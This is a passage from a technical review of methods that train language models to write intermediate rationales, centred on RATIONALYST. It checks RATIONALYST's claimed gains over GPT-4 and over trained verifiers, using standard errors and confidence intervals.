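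Keeping every rationale that ends in the right answer is outcome supervision, so it also keeps bad rationales that reach the right answer by luck. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 percent of questions and guesses on the rest. With five answer options, a fifth of the guesses are right, so 12 of the 52 rationales it keeps per 100 questions are bad. With two options, 30 of 70 are bad. Zelikman and colleagues reported that settings with a high chance of guessing right yield many poor rationales, and they had no way to filter these out. Sampling more varied attempts made the problem worse by producing more right answers with wrong reasoning.

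### Thoughts that help predict the next words

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) replaced the known answer with the next words of an ordinary document. They continued training Mistral 7B on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages. After every token of a page, the model wrote a short hidden thought and then predicted what came next. Untrained thoughts mostly interfere with prediction, so a small added network set how much each prediction depended on the thought.

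The model wrote several thoughts at each position. The reward for a thought was

r = log p(next tokens | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next tokens | text so far),

where p̄ is the average probability over all the thoughts written at that position. If three thoughts give the true next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the rewards are 0.51, 0 and −1.10. Training then made the thought with the positive reward more likely. The researchers ignored negative rewards, which kept training more stable. They also scored several tokens ahead instead of one, because a thought should help with the meaning of what follows more than with the exact next word.

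Accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA, without any training on the test tasks. The model answered directly, with no visible reasoning chain, which is why the GSM8K scores are so low. Training on C4, a more general web collection, raised accuracy less, to 8.1 and 42.6 percent.

On average, the thoughts barely improved next-token prediction. They helped mostly with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. On a page about magnesium nitride, for example, a thought that recalled the reaction of magnesium with nitrogen made it easier to predict that the compound forms "by heating the metal". This fits Prystawski and colleagues' finding that an intermediate step helps when it connects facts that rarely appear together.

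The method takes a lot of compute because the model writes many tokens for each one it predicts, and it has no way to limit thoughts to the places where they would be useful. In several runs, accuracy on the test tasks eventually fell as training continued. The researchers warned that the reward does not prevent harmful or biased reasoning if it helps prediction.

### RATIONALYST: choosing documents and writing rationales

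Quiet-STaR trains the reasoner to generate its own rationales. Jiang and colleagues used the same principle to train a separate rationale model, RATIONALYST. Separating the two models makes training simpler, and RATIONALYST can in principle guide any reasoner.

The raw material came mainly from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of web pages, code, papers and other text. Most of it contains little reasoning, so the researchers first looked for documents that resembled reasoning problems. A small model called MPNet converted each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers averaged the embeddings of their test tasks' training sets and kept documents whose cosine similarity to this average exceeded 0.3. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They also dropped documents longer than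 2,000 tokens. The selection used no step labels, but it favoured text that resembled the eventual tests.

They then gave each passage to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, and asked it to copy the passage with rationales inserted after the sentences. The prompt included examples. They did the same with two sets of questions with worked answers, GSM8K and ECQA, the second of which adds written explanations to commonsense questions.

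Llama had access to the whole passage when it wrote a rationale, including the sentences the rationale was supposed to lead to. This resembles the hint in STaR and makes the task much easier than reasoning forwards. But a rationale can then reveal what comes next, which helps prediction without supplying a missing inference. One example passage in the prompt lists who did what on a medical paper. Its inserted rationale describes the text as "likely leading to a final approval statement", and the next sentence reports that all the authors approved the manuscript.

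### The filter

Many of the inserted rationales were wrong or useless. To filter them, the researchers measured how well Llama predicted the rest of the text with and without each one. Suppose rationale r stands just before token i of a text with n tokens, x₁ to xₙ. The weighted loss on the text that follows is

L(r) = − Σ 0.9^(j − i) log p(xⱼ | r, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed from j = i to n.

The rationale's gain is the loss without it minus the loss with it,

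gain(r) = L(no rationale) − L(r),

and the filter keeps the rationale if the gain is at least a threshold τ. Jiang and colleagues print the difference the other way round, which would keep the rationales that make the text harder to predict. Their verbal description, that a rationale must reduce the loss by at least τ, gives the rule above.

In the clip problem, for example, the solution continues "48 + 24" after "In May she sells 24 clips". The inserted rationale is "Now add the clips from the two months." The probabilities in this example are invented. The first weight is 1.

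| Next token | Probability without the rationale | Probability with it | Weight | Weighted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| + | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

The gain over these three tokens is 1.98. A rationale that only repeated "She sold 24 clips in May" would barely change the probabilities, so its gain would be near zero.

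Because each weight is 0.9 times the one before, about 90 percent of the total weight falls on the next 22 tokens. The filter therefore favors rationales that are useful within the next sentence or so, and it would give little credit to an observation that becomes useful a page later.

The researchers chose the threshold τ for the question sets by marking 100 examples by hand, half of them good rationales and half bad. They set it high enough that 95 percent of the rationales it kept were accurate, which gave 1.2 for GSM8K and 0.5 for ECQA. The Pile was too varied for this method, so they marked no examples from it and set τ to zero. Any rationale from the Pile that improved prediction at all could pass, and nobody measured what share were accurate.

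The filter can't detect a rationale that reveals the next sentence, because such a rationale makes the text very easy to predict. The researchers therefore instructed Llama to leave answers out. A rationale that reveals the next sentence still has some value as training data, since RATIONALYST sees only the earlier text and has to learn to anticipate what comes next, but it teaches the model to guess the next sentence instead of giving a reason for it.

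### How much survived

From its published percentages, the numbers of surviving rationales work out roughly as follows.

| Source | Rationales written | Share kept, % | Rationales kept, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17,566 | 19.5 | 3,400 |
| ECQA | 19,669 | 57.6 | 11,300 |
| Web crawl (Pile) | 853,200 | 2.9 | 24,700 |
| StackExchange (Pile) | 113,600 | 29.8 | 33,900 |
| GitHub (Pile) | 45,800 | 2.6 | 1,200 |
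| Hacker News (Pile) | 24,400 | 9.4 | 2,300 |
| PubMed Central (Pile) | 18,600 | 3.2 | 600 |
| Wikipedia (Pile) | 23,000 | 7.8 | 1,800 |

Jiang and colleagues report totals of about 65,000 rationales from the Pile and 14,000 from the two question sets. Only about 6 percent of the rationales from the Pile passed, even though the Pile had the most lenient threshold.

StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied roughly half of the Pile rationales that passed the filter, though it accounted for only a tenth of those written. The researchers suggest that its format is close to their reasoning tasks and that it contains more reasoning to begin with. The general web crawl also contributed, but about 34 of every 35 rationales written for it failed the filter. This qualifies the idea of learning from ordinary text, since the richest source was one where people explain answers to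 questions.

The researchers also looked at some of the rationales from the Pile and found that "most filtered rationales describe the preceding context rather than guiding future reasoning". "Filtered" could mean removed or kept. The remark follows a comment on the low yield, so it probably explains why so many rationales were removed. Elsewhere in the paper, however, "filtered rationales" are the ones that were kept. If that is also the meaning here, most of the Pile rationales in the training data only described earlier text.

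### Training the rationale model

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 79,000 surviving rationales. The input was either the text before the rationale or the question and the steps so far, and the target was only the rationale, not the answer. When the researchers graded a sample of the model's output on unseen problems, the sample's accuracy was close to the level they had set for the filter.

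The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the rationales, filtered them and served as the starting point for RATIONALYST. Any improvement therefore can't come from copying a stronger model, a common explanation for gains from machine-written training data.

On a MATH problem with the equations 2x − 9y = 14 and 6x = 42 + y, the trained model proposed isolating y in the second equation, substituting the result into the first, solving for x, using x to find y, and multiplying the two values. These rationales are closer to a plan than to a justification, because they lay out what to do next, whereas the principle that people who break rules get punished explains why an event follows. Both kinds fit the filter's definition of a good rationale because they make the next line easier to predict.

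Jiang and colleagues also found RATIONALYST's rationales easier to understand than Quiet-STaR's on the same problems. They attribute this to Quiet-STaR being rewarded for the accuracy of its final prediction, but its reward was the probability of the text that followed. A simpler explanation is that Quiet-STaR's thoughts are short fragments shaped only by their effect on prediction, while RATIONALYST learned from complete sentences that an instruction-following model had written.

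### Guiding the next step

RATIONALYST guides a reasoner one step at a time:

1. RATIONALYST reads the question and the steps so far, and writes a rationale for the next step.
2. The reasoner reads the same question and steps, but not the rationale, and proposes several possible next steps.
3. A language model estimates the probability of each proposed step, given the question, the earlier steps and the rationale.
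4. The system adds the likeliest step to the chain and repeats the process until the reasoner gives a final answer.

In the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was both the reasoner and the model that estimated the probabilities. The extra rationales added less than 5 percent to the running time because they are short and the system batches requests, but memory use roughly doubled.

Suppose the reasoner has just written "In May she sells 48 ÷ 2 = 24 clips" and RATIONALYST writes "Now add the clips from the two months." The probabilities in this example are also invented.

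| Proposed next step | Without the rationale | With the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| In April she sells 48 − 24 = 24 more clips than in May. | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| Altogether she sells 48 + 24 = 72 clips. | 0.0080 | 0.0600 |
| Altogether she sells 48 + 24 = 62 clips. | 0.0005 | 0.0040 |

Without the rationale, the likeliest step is a true statement that doesn't help to answer the question. With it, the system chooses the addition.

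Jiang and colleagues call this implicit supervision because the rationale affects the choice between steps without entering the reasoner's context. In their explicit version, the system temporarily adds the rationale to that context, and the reasoner both proposes the steps and estimates their probabilities. The two versions differ most when the rationale is wrong. If RATIONALYST had written "Now multiply the two months", an explicit system might have only multiplications to choose from. An implicit system could still have the correct sum among its candidates, and might choose it if the earlier text made it likely enough. Implicit supervision was more accurate in the researchers' tests, which they attributed to this tolerance of imperfect rationales.

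### Guidance without a verdict

RATIONALYST acts on every step, but it doesn't check whether a step is correct. In the example, the rationale makes both sums more likely by about the same factor. The preference for 72 over 62 comes from the arithmetic ability of the model that estimates the probabilities. If that model got a calculation wrong, the rationale "add the two months" would not stop it from choosing the wrong total.

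These probabilities also can't be read like a PRM's scores. The highest value in the table, 0.06, belongs to a correct step, whereas a PRM score of 0.06 would suggest that the step is probably wrong. Any particular wording of a step has a low probability because there are many ways to say the same thing. The published algorithm also doesn't correct for length, so long steps tend to score lower than short ones. The probabilities can rank alternatives at one point in a chain, but they can't be compared across problems.

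RATIONALYST always adds the most likely candidate step, even if every candidate is false, because it has no minimum score for accepting one. It therefore can't indicate that something has gone wrong. Unlike a process reward model, it can only influence which step comes next.

The weakness arises because the rationales were selected for making the following text easier to predict, and that text isn't always true. If a web page argues for a false cure, a rationale that helps predict its next claim passes this test, however bad the argument. In worked mathematics the next line is usually correct, so predicting it and reasoning correctly mostly coincide, but they do so less often on the open web.

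### Rewarding the reasoner for predicting text

From 2025, most researchers who pursued the idea trained the reasoner itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned next-token prediction into a reasoning task. Given the start of a text, the model writes a reasoning chain and then predicts what comes next. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the next token or tokens and 0 otherwise. The researchers expected little reward hacking because the prediction is compared directly with the document.

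"Reinforcement Pre-Training" describes its method as a way to use reinforcement learning on web text, but the experiment used the problems and solutions of OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. A smaller model first found the tokens that were hard to predict, and training concentrated on those. The starting model, with 14 billion parameters, had already learned to reason from the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

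| Next-token accuracy, % | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After reinforcement pre-training, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Before training, the model could barely predict when asked to reason first, so most of the improvement in the last two rows must come from learning an unfamiliar task. The gain over direct prediction was 3 to 4 percentage points. The trained model also improved on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 68.9 to 71.1 percent when it reasoned before answering.

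The reasoning that earns this reward isn't always about the subject of the text. In a published example, a passage on the mathematics of vectors breaks off after "we can go over some", and the model considers which words commonly follow that phrase, such as "examples", "steps" and "methods". This is a sensible way to predict text, but it teaches little about vectors.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used a more graded reward. It is the same comparison as RATIONALYST's filter, applied to a single token:

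r = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far).

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If a thought raises the probability of "48" from 0.20 to 0.60, the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. A thought that raises the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.30 also earns a large reward, while Dong and colleagues' method would give it nothing if the model then chose a different token. The slow updating is a precaution against reward hacking. The model in training would drift too far from a frozen copy, and a copy that always matched the model would push the rewards towards zero.

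The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, compared models on mathematics and science tests before and after post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on worked reasoning followed by reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

| Model and pretraining | Average before post-training, % | Average after post-training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no further pretraining | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary training on the same text | 30.9 | 39.9 |
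| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron 12B, ordinary pretraining | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

Post-training reduces the improvement but does not eliminate it. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the improvement falls from 18.5 points to 2.8, so most of the early advantage came from abilities that ordinary post-training also provides. Before post-training, the larger model's accuracy fell from 70.6 to 57.2 percent on AMC23, a small competition test, while its scores on most other tests rose.

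Writing long thoughts takes much more computation than ordinary training on the same text, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared the methods using the same amount of computation. Ordinary training could then use 35 times as much text, but it averaged 38.0 percent against 43.4 percent for RLP. Reinforcement pre-training, run on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with equal computation and the same data, scored 36.7 percent on mathematics and 34.4 percent on science, compared with 46.0 and 38.8 percent for RLP. The second comparison favours RLP's graded reward, but the team that designed that reward ran both comparisons.

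The method raised the small model's average score from 34.2 to 42.1 percent when the training text came only from a web crawl. The researchers present this as evidence that the method works on text without special reasoning content, but they also describe the crawl data as question-and-answer pairs from web pages. The data may therefore have had the same advantage as StackExchange did for RATIONALYST. The thoughts were also far longer than RATIONALYST's one-sentence rationales. The model averaged 42.2 percent with thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, but only 11.5 percent with a limit of 64.

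### Adding thoughts to the training text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, used a method closer to RATIONALYST's extraction stage. They treat a document as the compressed result of a longer train of thought, and have a model write out the missing background and reasoning before each passage. They then train a reasoner on the thoughts and passages together by ordinary next-token prediction.

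In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the thoughts for 480 million tokens of mathematical web text, and the reasoner was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Each method in the table had a total training budget of 8 billion tokens.

| Training text for TinyLlama | MATH, % | GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| New text of the same kind, never repeated | 11.2 | 13.3 |
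| The original text, rephrased by GPT-4o-mini with reasoning steps | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The original text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The third row is the fairest comparison for the fourth, because both contain reasoning from the same stronger model. The separate thoughts added 6.0 points on MATH. Rephrasing could also produce the other 13.7 points of the gain over repeated text.

To reduce the dependence on a stronger model, the researchers had TinyLlama write its own thoughts after a short start on GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage X it wrote four candidate thoughts, and the system drew one of them with a probability proportional to the weight

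w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X).

Here p(Z) is the probability of thought Z given only the earlier text, p(X | Z) is the probability of the passage given that text and the thought, and q(Z | X) is the probability that the model writes Z when it can see the passage. Dividing by q corrects for thoughts the model generates too often.

The factor p(Z) penalizes leaks that RATIONALYST's filter can't catch. Suppose a passage has a probability of 0.05 without any thought. A thought that copies the passage makes it certain, but the thought is as unlikely as the passage, so p(Z) × p(X | Z) = 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. A thought that gives a plausible reason might have a probability of 0.30 and raise the passage's probability to 0.50, for a product of 0.15. If the model generates both thoughts equally often, the system is three times as likely to select the reason as the copy. Under RATIONALYST's rule, both would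 pass easily, and the copy would have the larger gain.

Accuracy on MATH rose over three rounds in which each new model wrote the thoughts that the next one trained on. When the researchers fine-tuned the models before testing them, accuracy also rose in the fourth round. The experiment is small, but it shows that a model can improve the rationales it learns from without known answers to check them against.

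The methods in this line of work differ mainly in what a thought has to achieve and in which model learns from it.

| Method | Test for a good thought | Can its writer see the text that follows? | Model that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | It ends in the known answer | Only the answer, as a hint after a failure | Reasoner |
| Quiet-STaR | It predicts the next tokens better than the average thought | No | Reasoner |
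| RATIONALYST | It predicts later text better than no rationale | Yes | Separate rationale model |
| Reinforcement pre-training | It ends in the exact next token or tokens | No | Reasoner |
| RLP | It predicts the next token better than no thought | No | Reasoner |
| Latent thoughts | It is plausible in itself and makes the passage likely | Yes | Reasoner |

Other projects have varied the unit of text or the form of the thought. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the next segment of unlabelled text instead of the next token. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages until it can do ordinary next-token prediction without writing the hidden thoughts. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement pre-training to models that repeat their internal computation several times. This work has so far been limited to models with at most 2.6 billion parameters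 and mainly to competition mathematics. *REER-PT* (August 2026) returns to adding reasoning to pretraining text, guided by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a passage.

### Separate step supervisors since RATIONALYST

No later group appears to have trained a separate step supervisor on rationales from ordinary text. Ruan and colleagues describe RATIONALYST as pretraining for a process reward model, but they train the reasoning model itself on their own rationales. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces automatic step supervision to sampled continuations, final-answer labels and the judgements of other models.

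The nearest successor is a PRM that learns from a language model's own predictions. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, insert a plus sign after each step they suppose to be correct and a minus sign after the first step they suppose to be wrong. A language model then gives the probability of each sign. If the first error is at step j, the score is

S(j) = log p(minus after step j) + Σ log p(plus after step t), summed over the steps t before j.

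For the chain 48, 96, 144 from the clip problem, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a plus after the first line and 0.7 to a minus after the second. Placing the error at the second line then scores log 0.9 + log 0.7 = −0.46, and placing it at the first scores log 0.1 = −2.30. The researchers train a PRM to choose high-scoring positions, without human labels or known answers.

This method also uses predictability as its standard, but it predicts verdicts on steps instead of the text that follows them. It therefore produces a judgement of where a chain goes wrong, which RATIONALYST does not. It is trained on the model-written solutions in PRM800K, without their labels, rather than on ordinary text.

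The method also has a problem that affects any measure based on prediction: repeated patterns can score well because they are easy to predict. The researchers score several solutions together, because language models tend to judge better when they can compare. If every solution in a group had its error marked at the same position, the score could become very high regardless of where the errors actually were. The researchers had to add a correction for this.

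Three related projects reduce the need for labels in other ways. *FreePRM* (2025) and *ScalePRM* (2025) train PRMs without human step labels, but they too learn from solutions to set problems. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data, but the model isn't designed to find unstated rationales between the sentences of a document.

Developers probably moved away from separate rationale models partly to avoid running a second model at every step. Once they have a way to recognise useful rationales, they can train the reasoner to produce them itself. The reasoner can also learn to write thoughts much longer than a one-sentence hint. However, the same model then both generates the reasoning and evaluates whether it helps, so no independent model supervises its steps.

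## The rationale model against GPT-4 and a verifier trained on the same data, 2024

Jiang and colleagues tested RATIONALYST on seven sets of questions and compared it with other verifiers on two of them. They reported an average gain of 3.9 percentage points over an unguided reasoner, and higher accuracy than both GPT-4 and a verifier "fine-tuned on matching training sets". The evidence for the gain over the unguided reasoner is much stronger than the evidence that RATIONALYST outperforms either verifier.

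### Seven tests with and without guidance

In every test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did the reasoning, writing one sentence at a time and proposing three versions of each. With RATIONALYST, the system kept the version that the rationale made most likely. In the baseline, it picked one of the three at random, which amounts to ordinary sampling. A program graded only the final answers.

Three of the tests are new here. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. In ProofWriter, it draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and in ARC, it answers school science questions. The table also includes a version of RATIONALYST trained without the rationales from the Pile.

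| Test | Questions | No verifier, % | RATIONALYST without the Pile, % | Full RATIONALYST, % | Full gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 77.6 | 80.3 | 81.6 | 4.0 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 28.0 | 31.4 | 32.5 | 4.5 |
| ECQA | 17,944 | 72.6 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,000 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| ProofWriter | 600 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| ARC | 1,172 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 80.7 | 3.1 |
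| MMLU-Pro | 12,000 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 45.3 | 5.7 |

The gains in this table average 3.8 points. The stated average of 3.9 is correct only if the ECQA score is 76.2, as in the paper's comparison with other verifiers. Jiang and colleagues' June 2025 revision still contains both scores. The number of ECQA questions, 17,944, also looks wrong because it is supposed to be the size of the validation set but is more than twice the size of the training set.

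To judge whether gains of this size could be luck, we need their standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that could have been asked. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and the standard error of the difference between systems A and B is

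SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²).

The 4.0-point gain on GSM8K has a standard error of 1.6 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) of 0.9 to 7.1. The interval is 2.7 to 6.3 for MATH and 4.5 to 6.9 for MMLU-Pro. Only ARC's interval, from −0.2 to 6.4, includes zero. Because there were gains on all seven tests, chance is a poor explanation for the overall improvement.

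The question sets GSM8K and ECQA supplied training rationales, but the average gain was slightly larger on the other five tests, at 3.9 points. RATIONALYST therefore learned something more general than the style of its training questions, although the researchers had chosen the Pile documents for their similarity to the tested tasks' training sets.

The baseline may have been a little low, however. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3 8B*, a catalogue page for the model, lists scores of 79.6 percent on GSM8K and 30.0 percent on MATH for the same instruction-tuned Llama, both 2 points above the baseline. Measured from those scores, RATIONALYST's gains would be 2.0 and 2.5 points, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, probably contributed to the lower baseline. Jiang and colleagues used 0.7 to get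 varied candidate steps, and found that this slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K compared with the usual setting of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely token.

### What the web rationales added

Removing the Pile rationales lowered accuracy on every test, by 0.7 points on ECQA and up to 4.1 on MMLU-Pro. The average gain over the unguided reasoner fell from 3.8 to 1.9 points, so the Pile accounts for about half of that gain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that web text exposes the model to more kinds of reasoning and more specialised knowledge. That would fit the large effect on MMLU-Pro, whose questions cover many subjects.

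Except for the drop on MMLU-Pro, each of these drops is small enough to be sampling error. If the Pile made no difference, all seven scores would fall by chance only about one time in 128. That calculation treats the seven results as independent, but they come from the same two trained models, and a lucky training run could raise all of one model's scores together. *Mind the Gap* reports differences of about 3 points between models trained on almost the same data.

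The experiment also changed both the number of rationales and their source. The full model learned from about 79,000 rationales and the reduced one from 14,000, so part of the benefit may come from having more examples. Training a version on 79,000 rationales from worked questions would separate the effect of quantity from that of web text.

The researchers also did not test whether a model needs rationales to benefit from the selected documents. They argue that it does, because many language models have already trained on the Pile and would gain little from seeing the same text again, and because rationales contain the reasoning itself. Both arguments are plausible, but testing them would require fine-tuning the same Llama model on the selected documents without the rationales.

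### Why showing the rationale to the reasoner did not help

Jiang and colleagues also compared implicit supervision, in which the rationale only affects the choice between steps, with explicit supervision, in which the reasoner reads the rationale first.

| Method | GSM8K, % | ECQA, % |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 77.6 | 72.6 |
| Explicit supervision | 77.5 | 72.2 |
| Implicit supervision | 80.3 | 74.5 |

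After reading the outputs, the researchers attributed implicit supervision's advantage to its greater tolerance of bad rationales. But explicit supervision scored slightly below no supervision, so the rationales were useful for choosing between steps but, on average, didn't help as instructions. This fits poorly with the paper's original motivation, which was that reasoners go wrong because they leave rationales unstated. If that were the main problem, supplying the rationales should have helped. Good rationales may have helped and bad ones cancelled the benefit, but the average scores can't show this.

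The paper describes one rationale model in this experiment as trained only on GSM8K and the other only on ECQA, but their scores under implicit supervision are identical to those of the model trained on both datasets. Either adding the second dataset did not change the scores to one decimal place, or the paper reports the same results twice.

### The comparison with other verifiers

Jiang and colleagues compared the rationale model with other verifiers only on GSM8K and ECQA. They prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4 to judge reasoning steps, without further training. They also fine-tuned Llama as an outcome verifier on each benchmark's training set, following Cobbe and colleagues' method.

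| Supervision | GSM8K, % | ECQA, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted to judge steps | 77.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4, prompted to judge steps | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned as an outcome verifier | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| RATIONALYST without the Pile | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| Full RATIONALYST | 81.6 | 76.2 |

The prompted Llama did no better than random choice, and the researchers think it had trouble distinguishing between its own outputs. GPT-4 judged better with the same prompt, improving on the baseline by more than 2 points on each test.

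RATIONALYST's lead over GPT-4 on GSM8K is 1.6 points, or 21 of the 1,319 problems. The standard errors of the two scores are

√(0.816 × 0.184 / 1,319) = 1.07 points and √(0.800 × 0.200 / 1,319) = 1.10 points,

so the standard error of the difference is √(1.07² + 1.10²) = 1.53 points. The lead is about one standard error, and its 95 percent interval runs from −1.4 to 4.6. On this evidence, GPT-4 could be the better judge.

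This calculation ignores the fact that both systems answered the same questions. Miller recommends comparing them question by question, because a problem that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. The standard error then becomes

√(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ SE(A) SE(B)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' scores across questions. With ρ = 0.5 the standard error falls to 1.08 points and the interval becomes −0.5 to 3.7. The interval excludes zero only if ρ is above about 0.72. Put differently, the two systems would have to disagree about fewer than 115 of the 1,319 problems, with one right and the other wrong. The paper's tables give only averages, so a reader can't tell how often they disagreed.

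These intervals don't cover everything that could change on a second attempt, such as the prompt's wording or the outcome of the training run. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluation results, notes that two runs of one model with random sampling can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small.

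RATIONALYST's lead on ECQA is 1.5 points if it scored 76.2 and 0.5 points if it scored 75.2. With 17,944 questions, a 1.5-point lead would be more than three standard errors and a 0.5-point lead only about one. If the validation set had 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.9 points and neither lead would be convincing.

Without the Pile rationales, RATIONALYST scored 0.3 points above GPT-4 on GSM8K and 0.2 points below it on ECQA. The evidence suggests that RATIONALYST did about as well as a prompted GPT-4. This is still useful because RATIONALYST is an 8-billion-parameter model that anyone can run without calling a commercial model at every step.

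### How the researchers used GPT-4

In this comparison, GPT-4 only chose among steps that the much smaller Llama had written. Its score therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-4 itself solves problems, and GPT-4 could not correct a solution when all three candidate steps were bad.

GPT-4 was prompted to give each partial solution a whole-number reward from 0 to 3, higher if the solution was more likely to be correct. The prompt included two worked examples: a correct subtraction, which was scored 3, and a solution that added where it should have subtracted, which was scored 1. Both examples had a one-sentence assessment before the number, so GPT-4 acted as a brief generative verifier.

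With three candidates and four possible rewards, ties are likely. The prompt also covered only correctness. In the clip problem, a perfect judge of correctness would give a 3 to both the correct total of 72 and the true but unhelpful comparison of April with May. With a rationale about adding the two months, the total would score higher. Some of RATIONALYST's lead may therefore come from the scoring method rather than from better judgement. A fairer prompt would have had GPT-4 rank the three steps by how well they advance the solution, or write a rationale for the system to use as it uses RATIONALYST's.

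RATIONALYST had also learned from rationales for the GSM8K and ECQA training questions, which were similar to the test questions. Jiang and colleagues attribute its lead to being designed for supervision, while GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, but the similar training questions could also explain it. MATH and MMLU-Pro would have separated these explanations better, since neither supplied training rationales and both have far more questions than GSM8K, but the researchers did not run GPT-4 as a judge on them.

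The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, pointed out that the comparison left out GPT-4o and o1, two newer OpenAI models. Later tests gave larger models the more direct task of finding the wrong step.

### How closely the outcome verifier was matched

Jiang and colleagues attribute RATIONALYST's lead over the outcome verifier to the richer feedback that process supervision provides. The fair comparison is between the verifier and the version of RATIONALYST trained without the Pile, because only that version learned from the same question sets as the verifier. It led by 1.1 points on GSM8K, which is about 15 problems and less than one standard error, and by 0.2 points on ECQA.

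Even a clear lead would have several possible explanations. The two models started from the same Llama and drew on the same questions, but they differed in at least three other ways:

- **What they learned to produce.** RATIONALYST learned to write a sentence about the next step, and the outcome verifier learned to judge whether a finished solution was right.
- **When they acted.** RATIONALYST chose between steps during the solution, while the verifier could only judge solutions that were already complete.
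- **What information their training contained.** Llama extracted the rationales from worked solutions and explanations that people had written. An outcome verifier trained by Cobbe and colleagues' method learns from a model's own solutions and needs only the answer key to label them.

The last difference may matter most, because Uesato and colleagues counted training on human-written solutions as a form of process supervision, and RATIONALYST received some of that information indirectly. Its lead could come from the human solutions, from acting earlier or from the use of rationales. OpenAI's matched experiment of 2023 avoided this problem by changing only the labels.

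The comparison did not include a PRM trained on step labels, although OpenAI had released PRM800K more than a year earlier and the Math-Shepherd method could produce step labels for GSM8K from its answer key. A PRM would have been the most informative rival because it also acts on each step, but by judging the step rather than supplying a rationale as RATIONALYST does. The results therefore don't show whether rationales are a better basis for step supervision than step labels.

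### Computation and majority voting

Jiang and colleagues report that the rationales add less than 5 percent to running time and roughly double memory use. These figures leave out the other extra computation, since the system also writes and scores three candidate steps where an unguided reasoner writes one.

An unguided reasoner could spend that computation on additional solutions. Suppose it writes three solutions to each GSM8K problem, each with a 77.6 percent chance of being right, and takes the majority answer. If the attempts were independent, at least two would be right 87 percent of the time:

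0.776³ + 3 × 0.776² × 0.224 = 0.87.

Real attempts tend to fail on the same hard problems, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, only part of this improvement would be enough for voting to match RATIONALYST's 81.6 percent. Voting alone had produced most of the gain in Luo and colleagues' tests of OmegaPRM.

An appendix to the RATIONALYST paper reports an improvement with majority voting over 64 samples, but the main comparisons don't include voting, so they don't show whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for rationales or for more samples.

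Another alternative that takes little compute is to choose the most likely of the three steps without any rationale. A reasoner sampling at a temperature of 0.7 sometimes proposes an unlikely step that is also wrong, and choosing the most likely step would avoid some of these errors. The baseline chose at random, so the gap between it and RATIONALYST includes both the benefit of the rationale and any benefit from preferring likely text.

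### A cleaner test

A better experiment would change one part of the supervision at a time while keeping the reasoner, the questions and the amount of computation the same. Several of the missing comparisons need little or no new training.

| Compare | With | To measure |
|---|---|---|
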